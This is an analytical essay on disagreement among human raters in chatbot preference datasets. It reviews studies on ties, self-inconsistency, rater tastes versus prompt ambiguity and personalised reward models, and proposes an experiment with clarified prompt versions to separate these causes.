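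Some datasets force raters to choose. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) lets raters decline to name a winner only when both responses are extremely bad, so they must state a preference even when both follow the prompt without a critical error. Zhang and colleagues don't list responses of equal quality as a cause of disagreement, partly because they had already removed the items on which no rater had a strong preference.

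In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) model the effect of a forced choice separately from differences in interpretation and lapses of attention. They compare forced choice with a form on which raters select every option they find reasonable. Like a "no preference" button, this form distinguishes raters who would accept either response from those who firmly prefer one, which a vote share can't do.

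Their model assumes that raters who accept the same options choose among them with the same probabilities, which may not be true of preferences about chatbots. A rater who mildly prefers brevity will probably pick the shorter of two good responses every time she has to choose. Forced choices could therefore make rater types look important on items where everyone would have accepted either response.

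Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, directly asked 20 Malaysian participants whether AI responses were acceptable. The prompts were questions on which people of different backgrounds might reasonably differ. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the responses. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 if one means the Federation of Malaya and 1963 if one means the formation of Malaysia.

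The 79% figure mostly reflects how readily participants accepted responses. They marked 65% of all responses as acceptable. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted at least two responses on about 80% of prompts. The study shows that people often find more than one answer acceptable, which a forced choice would hide, but not that they agree on which ones. The figure also may not apply to everyday requests, because the researchers chose value-laden topics and tried to generate responses that took different sides.

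Weak preferences also seem less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated 73.9% of their "much better" choices but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to track how annotators read. Those who disagreed with others went back and forth between the two responses more often, which the researchers interpret as indecision. The researchers didn't find that annotators who read less of a response disagreed more.

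A tie button won't separate the cases cleanly, because some people use it more readily than others. Among the experts who judged aesthetics, one never declared a tie and another declared one in 25.7% of comparisons. Two people with the same opinion of both responses may therefore label the pair differently, one as a tie and the other as a slight win.

Findings differ on where ties occur. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and pairs with smaller winning margins tended to have more ties (correlation −0.575). This fits the finding in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) that people agree less when the systems they compare are similar in quality.

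In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found draws in 30–40% of comparisons in three datasets from the same website. The gap between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference to how likely a draw was. This may be compatible with the correlation across pairs of models. A model's overall rating is a poor guide to how it did on one query, but the correlation averages over hundreds of queries and can reveal a weak effect.

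The query did matter in Tang and colleagues' data. Draws were 37% more likely than average on queries that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy and 35% more likely on those it rated as fully objective, presumably because both chatbots gave the right answer. These are about the least ambiguous prompts a user can write, yet people would often have disagreed if the website had made them pick a winner.

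## Do raters have stable preferences that carry over to new prompts?

Some of a rater's habits, such as how generously she scores, carry over from one prompt to the next, but it is less clear that her tastes do. A few small studies have found raters who consistently favour the same kind of response. But in the largest tests on real preference data, reward models fitted to individual raters predicted their choices on new prompts no better than a single model fitted to everyone. Raters also often contradict themselves, which limits how well any model could predict their choices.

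Testing whether raters' preferences are stable requires a different test from testing whether they carry over to new prompts. The raters in World A would repeat all their answers if they saw the same prompts again, but their past choices would not help predict their choices on new prompts.

### Giving the same answer twice

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, checks whether raters contradicted themselves in two datasets. PRISM participants scored how much they liked chatbot responses, and 100 people scored how harmful the prompts in PluriHarms were, both on scales that run up to 100. The paper compares pairs of similar items scored by the same person and counts a pair as inconsistent if the scores are at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

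Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves, because many of the pairs didn't repeat the same item. Nearly all of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. Someone who gives different scores to two different answers isn't being inconsistent. The PRISM figure also depends heavily on which pairs are included. A robustness check in the same paper, with the same similarity threshold, covers 43,933 pairs and finds 55% of them inconsistent. The larger set probably includes rival responses to a single prompt, which people ought to score differently.

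In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of prompts differ in ways that should affect the score. For example, one prompt is about how a school records and shares grades, and the other is about what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. These four pairs account for 392 of the 673 observations and about two-thirds of the inconsistent ones.

The other three pairs each contain the same request in different words, so they are a better test. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person scored two versions of a request for a way around a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

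Some of these differences come from a shared reaction to the wording rather than from unstable individuals. The average score for the reactor requests was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other, so people tended to agree that one sounded worse. The rate of large differences also varied by topic. It was 24.2% for the reactor pair and 22.2% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, but only 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which nearly everyone considered harmless.

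In PRISM, some people scored the same model's identical response to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these repeats, which they chose from pairs of scores at least 15 points apart. The differences ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35. One participant scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. We can't tell from these cases how often raters contradict themselves, because we don't have a count of the repeats that received similar scores.

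The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no real view. The idea goes back to a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random. Another 14 were *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One participant rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 the first time and 54 the next, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

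These classifications are interpretations, and they are closely related to the content being rated. The researchers put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries in the non-attitude category because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. Small talk is probably also overrepresented among exact repeats, since a chatbot rarely writes the same long answer twice. People may rate more substantive responses more consistently.

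For comparisons between two responses, the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is more informative, though it comes from only ten raters, who contradicted themselves the other 32% of the time. Two different raters can't disagree on more than half of items on average, so these raters disagreed with each other at most 18 percentage points more often than they contradicted themselves, and the average persistent disagreement, τ, was at most 0.36. If different raters disagreed 35% of the time, as in the least consistent data that Pitis and colleagues cite, the gap would be only 3 points and τ would be 0.06. The 32% and 35% rates come from different people and items, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that there could be little lasting disagreement even when raters often disagree.

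### Who is inconsistent?

If some people were much less consistent than others, developers might hope to identify them from a questionnaire. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this in PluriHarms. For each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores.

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. In a mixed model of 97 people, race, gender, age, education, income, politics and the psychological measures all failed to predict the ratio at the 5% significance level. The variance component was 0.036 for themes and 0.008 for people, so the ratio depended more on the theme than on the rater.

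The ratio measures how widely a person's scores vary within a theme, not how often she changes her answers. Someone who sees a large difference in harm between two prompts about privacy will have a high ratio, even if she would score each prompt the same way next month. The study therefore shows that personal traits don't predict how widely scores vary within a theme, but they might still predict how often people change their answers.

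People with high ratios also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, so a developer who removed them as unreliable would remove many of the more lenient raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five drawn only from people with low ratios, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts. Some of those verdicts may have changed because the panels excluded people who really disagreed.

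### Changes that outlast a passing mood

Repeat labels measure persistent disagreement only if a rater's moods on the two occasions are independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe how those moods could be related. They define a *rater state shift* as a systematic, sustained change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-regulation, caused partly by working conditions. For example, people who spend weeks labelling distressing material might start to favour replies that offer immediate emotional reassurance.

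In their model, the reward r(x, A | s) depends on the rater's state s as well as on the prompt and response. Training fits the choice probabilities averaged over the states in which raters worked. If states vary independently around a stable preference, their effects largely cancel out in a large dataset. But if the same strain pushes many raters' choices in the same direction, collecting more labels won't remove the effect.

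This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation, and much less covers people who compare chatbot responses.

If such shifts do occur, the estimate of τ depends on when repeat labels are collected. Two labels from the same afternoon would share a state, so their covariance would include the state's effect and overestimate τ. If the labels were collected months apart, the same effect would count as noise. A state can also carry over between items. A tired rater who picks the shorter response all afternoon would appear to have a lasting preference for brevity, but she might choose differently the next morning.

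### Habits that identify a rater

People have labelling habits that extend to new items. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each judgment. One chose "neutral" most often, and another "contradiction". The classifier mentioned earlier identified the annotator from a single annotation 57.3% of the time on items it hadn't seen, compared with 25% for guessing.

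Much of that success may come from how people write. Another classifier used only surface features of the explanations, such as length, negation and quotation marks, and was right 50.2% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the annotators' names within each item 5,000 times, the differences in writing style were much smaller than in the real data, so annotators do have consistent writing habits. But recognising an annotator's writing doesn't tell us which of two chatbot responses they will prefer.

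Two small studies mentioned earlier give more direct evidence about preferences. The students who compared short stories differed widely in how often they chose the reasoning model's story, and in *PERSONAJUDGE*, evaluators' past judgments were the best guide to their new ones. These studies leave open whether reward models can find similar tastes in the larger datasets that developers use.

### Predicting choices on new prompts

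Eldagla and colleagues tested this with a method called reward basis decomposition. It gives user u the reward

r_u(x, A) = φ(x, A)ᵀV(w + d_u),

where φ(x, A) again represents the prompt and response as a list of numbers, V combines those numbers into a few basic rewards, w contains the weights that everyone shares, and d_u is user u's personal adjustment. Setting every d_u to zero leaves a single shared reward. The drop in accuracy on held-out choices then shows how much the personal adjustments contribute.

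They applied the method to 200 users of Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries, with a median of 225 comparisons per user. They also fitted it to 60 simulated users whose preferences were set in advance, and tested how well it adapts to 60 real users who were not in the training data. The table shows the share of held-out choices that each model predicted correctly.

| Reward model | Simulated users | Real users | New real users |
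|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model, not fitted to the dataset | 48% | 64% | 64% |
| One reward shared by all users | 52% | 67% | 67% |
| Reward fitted to each user | 91% | 67% | 66% |

A personal reward made a very large difference for the simulated users, but for the real ones, removing the personal adjustments changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A reward fitted to a randomly chosen other user predicted a person's choices about as well as the reward fitted to that person. The figure for new users in the bottom row was measured after 50 comparisons from each user. With only five, the personal reward was 1.2 points worse than the shared one because it fitted the noise in those few choices.

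Eldagla and colleagues checked two ways they might have missed a benefit from personalisation. Their method penalises large adjustments, but removing the penalty didn't help. More data didn't help either, as the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons showed no gain. They also found no benefit in PRISM, which has 1,029 users but only about a tenth as many comparisons per user.

In Community Alignment, users chose the response with more words 50.8% of the time. This could mean that few people care about length, or that people with opposite tastes cancel each other out, as in World B. Opposite tastes should have produced a gain from the personal adjustments if φ contains information about length.

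Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, got a similar result from a different kind of text. Their TL;DR data contain about 179,000 samples in which people compared two summaries of a Reddit post. For the five annotators with the most labels, they compared a shared reward model, a separate model for each annotator, and more elaborate methods. Nearly all performed about equally well. Each annotator agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of items, so there was little individual disagreement to learn. Personal taste also matters less in judging summaries of a given post than in judging open-ended chats.

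### What could the accuracy tests have missed?

Accuracy can miss differences in taste because it depends only on which response a model predicts will win. Suppose half of raters choose the first response on some item 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 60% of the time. A shared model predicts the first response for everyone and is right 75% of the time. A model given each rater's type makes the same predictions, so its accuracy is also 75%. Yet the difference between the types adds 4.5 percentage points to the rate at which two raters disagree. The null results are therefore good evidence against tastes strong enough to reverse the majority's choice on many items, but weaker evidence against milder ones. Comparing the probabilities that the models assign to each choice would be more sensitive.

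Noise in raters' choices also limits how accurately a model can predict them. Suppose raters repeat 68% of their choices, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and a perfect model predicts each rater's exact probability of choosing each response. If raters choose the response they favour 80% of the time on every item, they repeat 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of their choices, and the model is right 80% of the time. If they always choose the same response on 36% of items and choose at random on the rest, they also repeat 68% of their choices, but the model is right only 68% of the time. Any other pattern with the same repeat rate gives an accuracy between 68% and 80%.

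Dong and colleagues call the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the limit set by raters' own consistency the "room for personalization". If the users of Community Alignment were as inconsistent as those ten raters, the shared model's 67% accuracy would be 1 to 13 points below that limit. Some of that gap would come from shared preferences that the model hasn't learned, so the part due to individual taste could be smaller than the whole gap.

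The choice of features also matters. Eldagla and colleagues took φ from another group's reward model, which was trained on pooled preferences. That training probably does little to make the model represent qualities that some people like and others dislike, since these cancel out in pooled data, so φ may miss them. The tests with planted tastes don't rule this out, because the researchers planted tastes for qualities that φ could represent. Even then, the method matched only about half of the simulated users to their planted taste.

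### Why simulated raters are easy to personalise for

Large reported gains from personalisation often come from studies that use simulated raters. Dong and colleagues used two such datasets. In P-SOUPS, the simulated users have opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so at least one user disagrees on every item. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models stand in for eight users. Personalised methods did much better on these datasets than on TL;DR, and when users strongly disagreed, the best and worst methods differed by up to 36%.

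Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also worked mainly with simulated users. Their method treats each person's reward as a weighted sum of a few basic rewards, and learns a new person's weights by asking them to compare pairs of responses. For one dataset, a language model played 84 users, each with two assigned traits, such as a liking for concise answers, and gave 100 preferences per user. The other dataset used prompts and users from PRISM, but a language model generated new labels because PRISM participants rarely judge the same responses. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the method was 10–15% better than a shared reward on AUC, which measures how well a model separates preferred responses from rejected ones.

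Such results show that a method can find types when they exist, but they are not evidence that real people have types, because the researchers built the types into the simulated users. A language model told to prefer concise answers applies that preference to every prompt, which makes it a rater from World B. Simulated users are also usually perfectly consistent, so the model can learn from every label. They tend to disagree strongly about qualities that are easy to detect in a response, whereas a real person's liking for brevity may depend on the question and compete with many other considerations.

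Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer compared 15 pairs of responses so that the system could learn their preferences, then judged 15 more pairs, each containing a default response from GPT-4o and a version tailored to that volunteer. The volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

That result is promising for the system, but it doesn't separate personal taste from shared taste. If tailoring made the responses clearer or more detailed in ways most people like, the volunteers would have preferred them even if they all had the same taste. Showing each volunteer some responses tailored to a different person would distinguish the two. Eldagla and colleagues made the equivalent comparison with rewards in Community Alignment, and a stranger's reward did as well as the user's own.

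### Generous and strict scorers

Some gains from modelling individual raters come from correcting for how they use the rating scale. Accounting for a rater's strictness will improve predictions of her scores, even though, as in the emoji study, strictness doesn't affect which of two responses she prefers.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, measured the size of this effect in PRISM. The method starts with a single reward model and fits a straight line for each rater:

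rater's score = slope × shared reward + offset.

The offset captures how generous the rater is, and the slope captures how strongly her scores respond to differences in the shared reward. People with few ratings would get erratic lines, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of her estimate),

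which gets closer to 1 as she provides more ratings.

Raj fitted one line per person for 1,394 people, who had between 6 and 144 ratings each. On held-out ratings, the typical error fell from 25.5 to 23.3 points, or 8.58%. But the share of pairs for which the model predicted the preferred response stayed at 68.34%, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which response scores higher, and all but one of the 1,394 estimated slopes were positive.

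Most of the improvement came from correcting for raters' generosity. Correcting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. The gain from the offsets appeared even when Raj scrambled the shared reward so that it carried no information about the responses, so that gain can't be evidence that raters have different tastes in responses.

The habit seems stable. When Raj fitted the lines to each person's earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the error still fell by 7.55%. Five ratings per person were enough to improve predictions, but correcting with only three made them worse. Demographics were a poor substitute for past ratings. Only gender had a statistically reliable relationship with the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

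In MultiPref, where raters say which of two responses is better, the same correction reduced the error by only 0.47%. A formula that had accurately predicted the gain for several sets of ratings predicted an 18% reduction for MultiPref. Raj attributes the wrong prediction to the formula's assumption that effects are normally distributed, which doesn't suit ordered categories. The gain may also be small because the method mostly corrects for how generously raters score, which doesn't affect comparisons.

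PEBS can't rule out rater types either. It measures everyone against the same reward, so it would miss a taste for some quality that the reward ignores. However, a person who consistently preferred what the shared reward scores badly would have a negative slope. Raj found almost nobody like that, although the method pulls slopes towards the average, which makes negative ones rarer.

Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and train new language models. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. The people in the test set had contributed nothing to the training data, so the new models couldn't have learned their personal preferences. The gains must have come from something that applied to people in general, so they aren't evidence of individual taste.

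### Experts and crowdworkers

If people with different backgrounds want different things from a chatbot, experts and crowdworkers should choose differently on the same items. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha compared the two crowdworkers and two experts who labelled each MultiPref item. Because two people often split, leaving no majority, the main analysis uses the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these items and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In the other disagreements, one group declared a tie. In MT-Bench, another dataset, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts differed on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

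Interchangeable raters could produce similar rates, so these rates are not strong evidence that the groups have different preferences. Suppose every rater, expert or not, chooses the more popular response on each item 66% of the time, the other response 16% of the time and a tie 18% of the time. The table compares MultiPref with what such raters would produce.

| | MultiPref | Interchangeable raters |
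|---|---|---|
| Two experts give different labels | 50% | 51% |
| Both groups are unanimous | 28% | 24% |
| Unanimous groups give different labels | 24% | 21% |
| Unanimous groups name opposite winners | 9% | 9% |

With two people per group, the groups sometimes appear to contradict each other because each is unanimous by luck, for opposite answers. But the example treats all items alike. If some items were easy and others contested, unanimous groups would mostly come from the easy ones, and chance would usually produce fewer contradictions. A better baseline would keep the four labels on each item and assign them to the two groups at random. Any contradictions in the real data beyond that baseline would reflect a difference between experts and crowdworkers.

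Other results suggest that crowdworkers and experts differ somewhat. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the items. All three agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points on the items where the model gave the same verdict in both response orders. That would be unlikely if the groups were interchangeable. But the experts might have been noisier or used ties differently, and either would lower their agreement with the models even if both groups had the same tastes.

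If experts shared a taste and applied it to every prompt, they would also tend to favour some chatbots over others, because chatbots differ in length and style. But replacing the crowdworkers' labels with the experts' changed each chatbot's win rate by at most 2.8 points and left the ranking of the six chatbots the same. Most of the differences on individual items therefore cancelled out across prompts, as expected if they came from noise or from separate readings of each prompt.

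We could learn little about individual types from even a clear difference between the groups. Experts may notice errors that other people miss, or they may read a technical prompt as a request for more depth. Either could make the groups disagree on average even if no expert had a preference that extended to ordinary prompts. Knowing a rater's group also doesn't help much to predict their choices when two experts give different labels on half of all items. Two groups could also agree perfectly on average while each contained equal numbers of people who like long and short answers. Tracking MultiPref's raters across items would show whether the same experts keep disagreeing with their colleagues in the same way.

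## What data would separate the two explanations?

The clearest evidence would come from an experiment in which raters judge the same pairs of responses, sometimes with the original prompt and sometimes with a sentence added about what the user wanted. None of the four public datasets compared below includes such an experiment. It would also have to ask raters about their own tastes, because the added sentence can lead them to set those tastes aside as well as clarify the prompt. The experiment would cost a modest amount if researchers only wanted averages over many items, but an enormous amount if they wanted a reliable diagnosis of each item.

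### What each part of a design identifies

Collecting several labels per item shows how often raters disagree, but if the labels are anonymous, we can't tell why they disagree. The three worlds with identical vote shares illustrate this.

A persistent identifier for each rater lets an analyst link her labels and look for habits. If a rater picks the longer response on 70% of her items, she may like long responses, or she may have received items on which the longer response was better. If other raters saw the same items and picked the longer response only half the time, the habit is probably hers. Shared items also let an analyst look for types of rater without naming an attribute in advance, though this works well only if many pairs of raters share several items. In one simple arrangement, everyone labels the same block of perhaps 50 items, and the remaining items are divided among the raters.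 Even then, a rater's habit could be a way of reading prompts, like that of the Leuven students who took "some" literally.

Having the same raters label the same comparisons again shows how much of the disagreement lasts, provided the delay is long enough for raters to forget their answers and for moods to pass. Reversing the order of the responses the second time also identifies raters who favour one side of the screen. But repeat labels can't show whether lasting disagreement arises because raters interpret the prompt differently or because they prefer different things.

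A "no preference" button identifies raters who have no view, but Saravanan and colleagues show that a single button gives only the total of several kinds of answer. A researcher who wants to distinguish "equally good" from "I can't compare these" therefore needs two buttons. It would also make sense to add an "it depends on what the user meant" button for vague prompts. This would record ambiguity directly, although a rater who notices only one reading won't press it. If the buttons also appear on the repeats, researchers can check whether the same people keep using them and whether those people's preferences differ from other raters' when they do choose.

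Researchers can also ask raters what they think the user wanted. If raters interpret the prompt differently and their interpretations predict which response they choose, ambiguity becomes a more plausible explanation. But a rater asked after choosing may invent an interpretation that justifies her choice, and one asked before may think harder about the prompt than usual. Researchers could measure the effect of order by asking a random half of the raters before they see the responses and the other half after they choose.

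All of these elements are observational. Showing a clarified prompt to a random subset of raters changes one suspected cause, the prompt's ambiguity, so any systematic difference between the groups must come from the added text.

### What four public datasets contain

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters per item | 4 | 3–5 | Almost always 1 | Several for some responses |
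| Rater identifiers | Yes | Collected | Yes | Yes |
| Shared items that link raters | Yes, but few per pair | Yes, but very few per pair | Almost none | Some |
| Planned repeats | No | No | No | No |
| How raters can express a tie | Tie option | Equal scores | Equal scores | No separate option: one favourite among four |
| Evidence of the rater's reading | Written reasons | None | Rater took part in the conversation | Rater took part in the conversation |
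| Random assignment to clarified prompts | No | No | No | No |

MultiPref has the most of what an analyst needs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 10,461 items and 227 raters, while Zhang and colleagues report 189 raters. Kaufmann and colleagues group labels by rater, so the identifiers are usable, and 26% of the labels are ties. But each item has only four raters. If the work was spread evenly, two raters would have only two to four items in common, too few to compare their patterns of agreement directly. An analyst can still estimate each rater's taste for a named attribute, such as length, because that requires only that rater's labels and an estimate of what other people chose.

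HelpSteer2 is sparser because it has about 1,000 raters and three to five per item, so most pairs of raters would have no items in common. Its original release also left out items with high disagreement, which Zhang and colleagues later restored. They report how many items each rater judged, so someone must have recorded the raters' identities, but an analyst should check that the released labels include them.

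In PRISM and Community Alignment, people judge replies in their own conversations. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) describes about 1,400 PRISM users who rated responses from 21 models. Users know what they meant by their own prompts, so disagreement mostly can't come from raters interpreting the same prompt differently. This makes the data better suited to studying tastes than ambiguity. Ambiguity returns when a developer pools the data, because two people may type the same words with different aims and the reward model receives only the words.

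The drawback is that raters have few items in common. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that many open datasets have diverse raters who each judge their own set of responses. Community Alignment is a partial exception, since different users judged some of the same responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the dataset, which has 3,603 raters with a median of 67 comparisons each.

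Community Alignment's two waves of collection, in spring and autumn 2025, are poorly suited to studying repeats because the second wave aimed to recruit more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most secondary schooling, nearly all of whom came from that wave. An analyst therefore can't easily tell an effect of education from an effect of when or how the vendor recruited people. New studies should recruit all groups at the same time.

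Researchers should also vary response attributes separately. In PRISM, the first responses in a conversation come from different models, so they differ in length, style and quality at once. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the identity of the responding model was the strongest predictor of how well a reward model did on a PRISM comparison. A rater who often picks one model's responses may like their length, tone or accuracy. Community Alignment avoids part of this problem by taking all four responses from the same model.

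### Four versions of each prompt

The experiment should start with items on which people have actually disagreed, such as the PostgreSQL item. A separate group of people reads the prompt without the responses and says what the user probably wants. Researchers take the two most common answers as intents A and B and write four versions of the prompt:

| Version | Text added to "Pretend you are a postgresql server." |
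|---|---|
| Original | None |
| Intent A | I want to practise typing commands and see how a server reacts. |
| Intent B | I teach beginners and each program introduces itself at the first lesson. |
| Irrelevant text | I am on my laptop at home and it is raining outside. |

Each addition is 12 words long, and the two responses stay the same throughout.

Suppose, as before, that 60% of raters read the original prompt as a request for a terminal, and that a rater picks the response that fits her reading 88% of the time. Compare this with a clear prompt on which half the raters pick the longer response 82% of the time and the other half pick it 18% of the time. For now, assume the added sentences have no bearing on length.

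| Version | Ambiguity: choose the terminal | Ambiguity: two raters disagree | Taste: choose the longer response | Taste: two raters disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| Irrelevant text | 58% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| Intent A | 88% | 21% | 50% | 50% |
| Intent B | 12% | 21% | 50% | 50% |

If ambiguity causes the disagreement, the majority's preference flips between intents A and B, and disagreement falls under both to 21%, the rate at which one of these raters contradicts herself on a repeat. So the right benchmark for a clarified prompt is raters' own inconsistency rather than perfect agreement. If tastes cause the disagreement, it stays about 20 points above the raters' self-contradiction rate of 30% in every version. If 70% of raters liked long responses, the longer response would win in all four versions.

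The repeats also help identify raters who interpret a vague prompt anew each time they see it. On the original PostgreSQL prompt, such raters would contradict themselves 49% of the time, as often as they disagree with each other. Stating the intent would cut both rates to 21%. An analyst who looked only for lasting disagreement would miss this effect.

The version with irrelevant text controls for the effect of adding any text, since a longer prompt may make raters read more carefully or take the request more seriously. The closest existing experiment, by Malaviya and colleagues, had no such control. They assigned conditions at random, but each person judged only one query, so nobody can tell from their data whether a rater's choices followed a pattern across items.

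They also sampled only one set of answers about the user for each query, so they could not test whether a different set would reverse the preference. With only intent A, disagreement might fall because the sentence favours the response that most people already liked. At the extreme, a sentence could name the better response, a case Pitis and colleagues mention when discussing the effect of added context. That would produce agreement whatever had caused the disagreement. Whoever writes the intents should therefore work from the prompt without seeing the responses. Some intents will then favour neither response, and the analysis should keep those items, since dropping them would exaggerate the effect of clarification.

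Pitis and colleagues' synthetic data show that people can follow whichever of two opposite contexts they are given. In blind checks of 100 samples, human choices matched the intended winner 97% of the time when the context listed what a good response should do, and 95% when it described the user's situation. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, and the researchers deliberately made the choices easy. Real responses that raters disagreed about won't always correspond so clearly to two intents.

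The added sentences need checking too. Malaviya and colleagues asked 251 people to check the follow-up questions and answers that language models had written. A majority considered about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the sets of answers realistic. To check the irrelevant sentence, a separate group should guess the user's intent with and without it, and their guesses should be about equally divided in both cases.

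Such checks should include some deliberately bad sentences, because high agreement can otherwise be due to chance. On one check in *PairPref*, two annotators agreed 97.75% of the time, but both chose one answer so often that chance alone would have produced 97.77% agreement.

A study with 80 raters and 100 vague items would be workable. Each rater sees every item once, with 25 items in each of the four versions, and researchers rotate the versions so that 20 raters judge each version of each item. No rater sees both intent A and intent B for the same prompt, because that would reveal the study's purpose. All 80 raters also judge 50 items with clear prompts, which show their tastes with little influence from ambiguity. Two weeks later, each rater repeats 15 of the vague items, ten in the original version and five with a stated intent.

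Another test is whether raters' choices on clear items predict their choices on vague ones. Under the taste explanation, a rater who usually picks the longer response on clear items should also tend to pick it on vague ones. Under the ambiguity explanation, her choices on clear items wouldn't predict her choice on a vague prompt, but what she says the user wanted should. A rater who reads prompts literally would show a consistent pattern across vague prompts, but it would disappear once the prompts stated the user's intent.

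These items are contested by design, so researchers also have to sample ordinary ones to learn how much clarification would help across a whole dataset.

### When an instruction overrides a taste

The predictions above assume that the added sentence doesn't mention anything raters have tastes about. In the necklace item, suppose everyone understands the question and the raters disagree only because half of them like detail. Nearly everyone will choose the short response if the prompt adds "answer in about 50 words", and the long one if it adds "explain every factor in detail". Disagreement falls and the majority choice changes with the added sentence, as the ambiguity explanation predicts, even though nobody misread the original prompt.

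The raters who prefer detail still do, but they have set that preference aside because the user asked for something else. A situation can make a preference irrelevant without changing it. *PairPref* uses this idea to test chatbots by keeping a user's preference and request fixed while changing only the situation.

Part of the remedy is to state what the user is trying to do and avoid instructions about style. Malaviya and colleagues' list of what queries leave out includes both purpose, such as whether someone is learning the programming tool Flask for work or as a hobby, and style, such as how long a summary should be. Pitis and colleagues' descriptions of a user's situation are also a better model here than their lists of criteria. But a purpose can imply a style; for example, a user who says she is about to board a plane probably wants a short answer.

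Researchers should therefore ask each rater two questions:

- Which response better suits this user?
- If you had the same purpose, but could have the answer written however you liked, which response would you rather receive?

An instruction can override a rater's taste when the question is about the user, but her taste can still affect her answer when the question is about herself, even though the purpose is the same. If "answer in about 50 words" were added to the necklace prompt, a rater who likes detail would choose the short response for the user and the long one for herself. If intent A were added to the PostgreSQL prompt, she would choose the terminal response both times, because the self-description is useless for practising commands.

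Here is what a mixture of the two causes might look like, using invented rates of disagreement:

| Question | Original prompt | Intent stated | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better for this user | 45% | 20% | 25 points |
| Better for the rater, given the same purpose | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

An analyst who asked raters only about the user would attribute 25 points of disagreement to ambiguity. The answers about raters' own preferences suggest that learning the purpose removed about 10 of those points, and that the other 15 disappeared because raters set their own tastes aside. If irrelevant text also reduced disagreement by 3 points on the question about raters' own preferences, the estimate for ambiguity would drop to 7.

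Some people want short answers when they are in a hurry and long ones when they aren't. They may disagree on the original prompt because they imagine different circumstances, and their preferences will converge once the prompt states the circumstances. This counts as ambiguity here, since the better response depends on a fact the prompt left out. It looks like a difference in taste only if the analyst sees a single item.

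The two questions won't separate the explanations perfectly. When the original prompt says nothing about the user, raters may answer the question about the user from their own taste, as the women in Leder's study may have done when they judged what other people would like. Raters may also give the same answer twice to seem consistent. Researchers can randomise which question comes first and compare raters' first answers, which no previous answer can have influenced.

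The 50 clear items provide a check that doesn't rely on raters' ability to separate the two questions. Suppose a rater's taste for long responses on those items predicts her choices for the user on the original prompts, but not once the prompt states an intent. If it still predicts what she would choose for herself, the added text has probably overridden her taste. Fifty labels are enough to detect a strong taste in one rater, but a mild one will often go unnoticed because the share of long responses she picks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Fitting one mixed model to all 80 raters makes it easier to detect mild tastes in the group.

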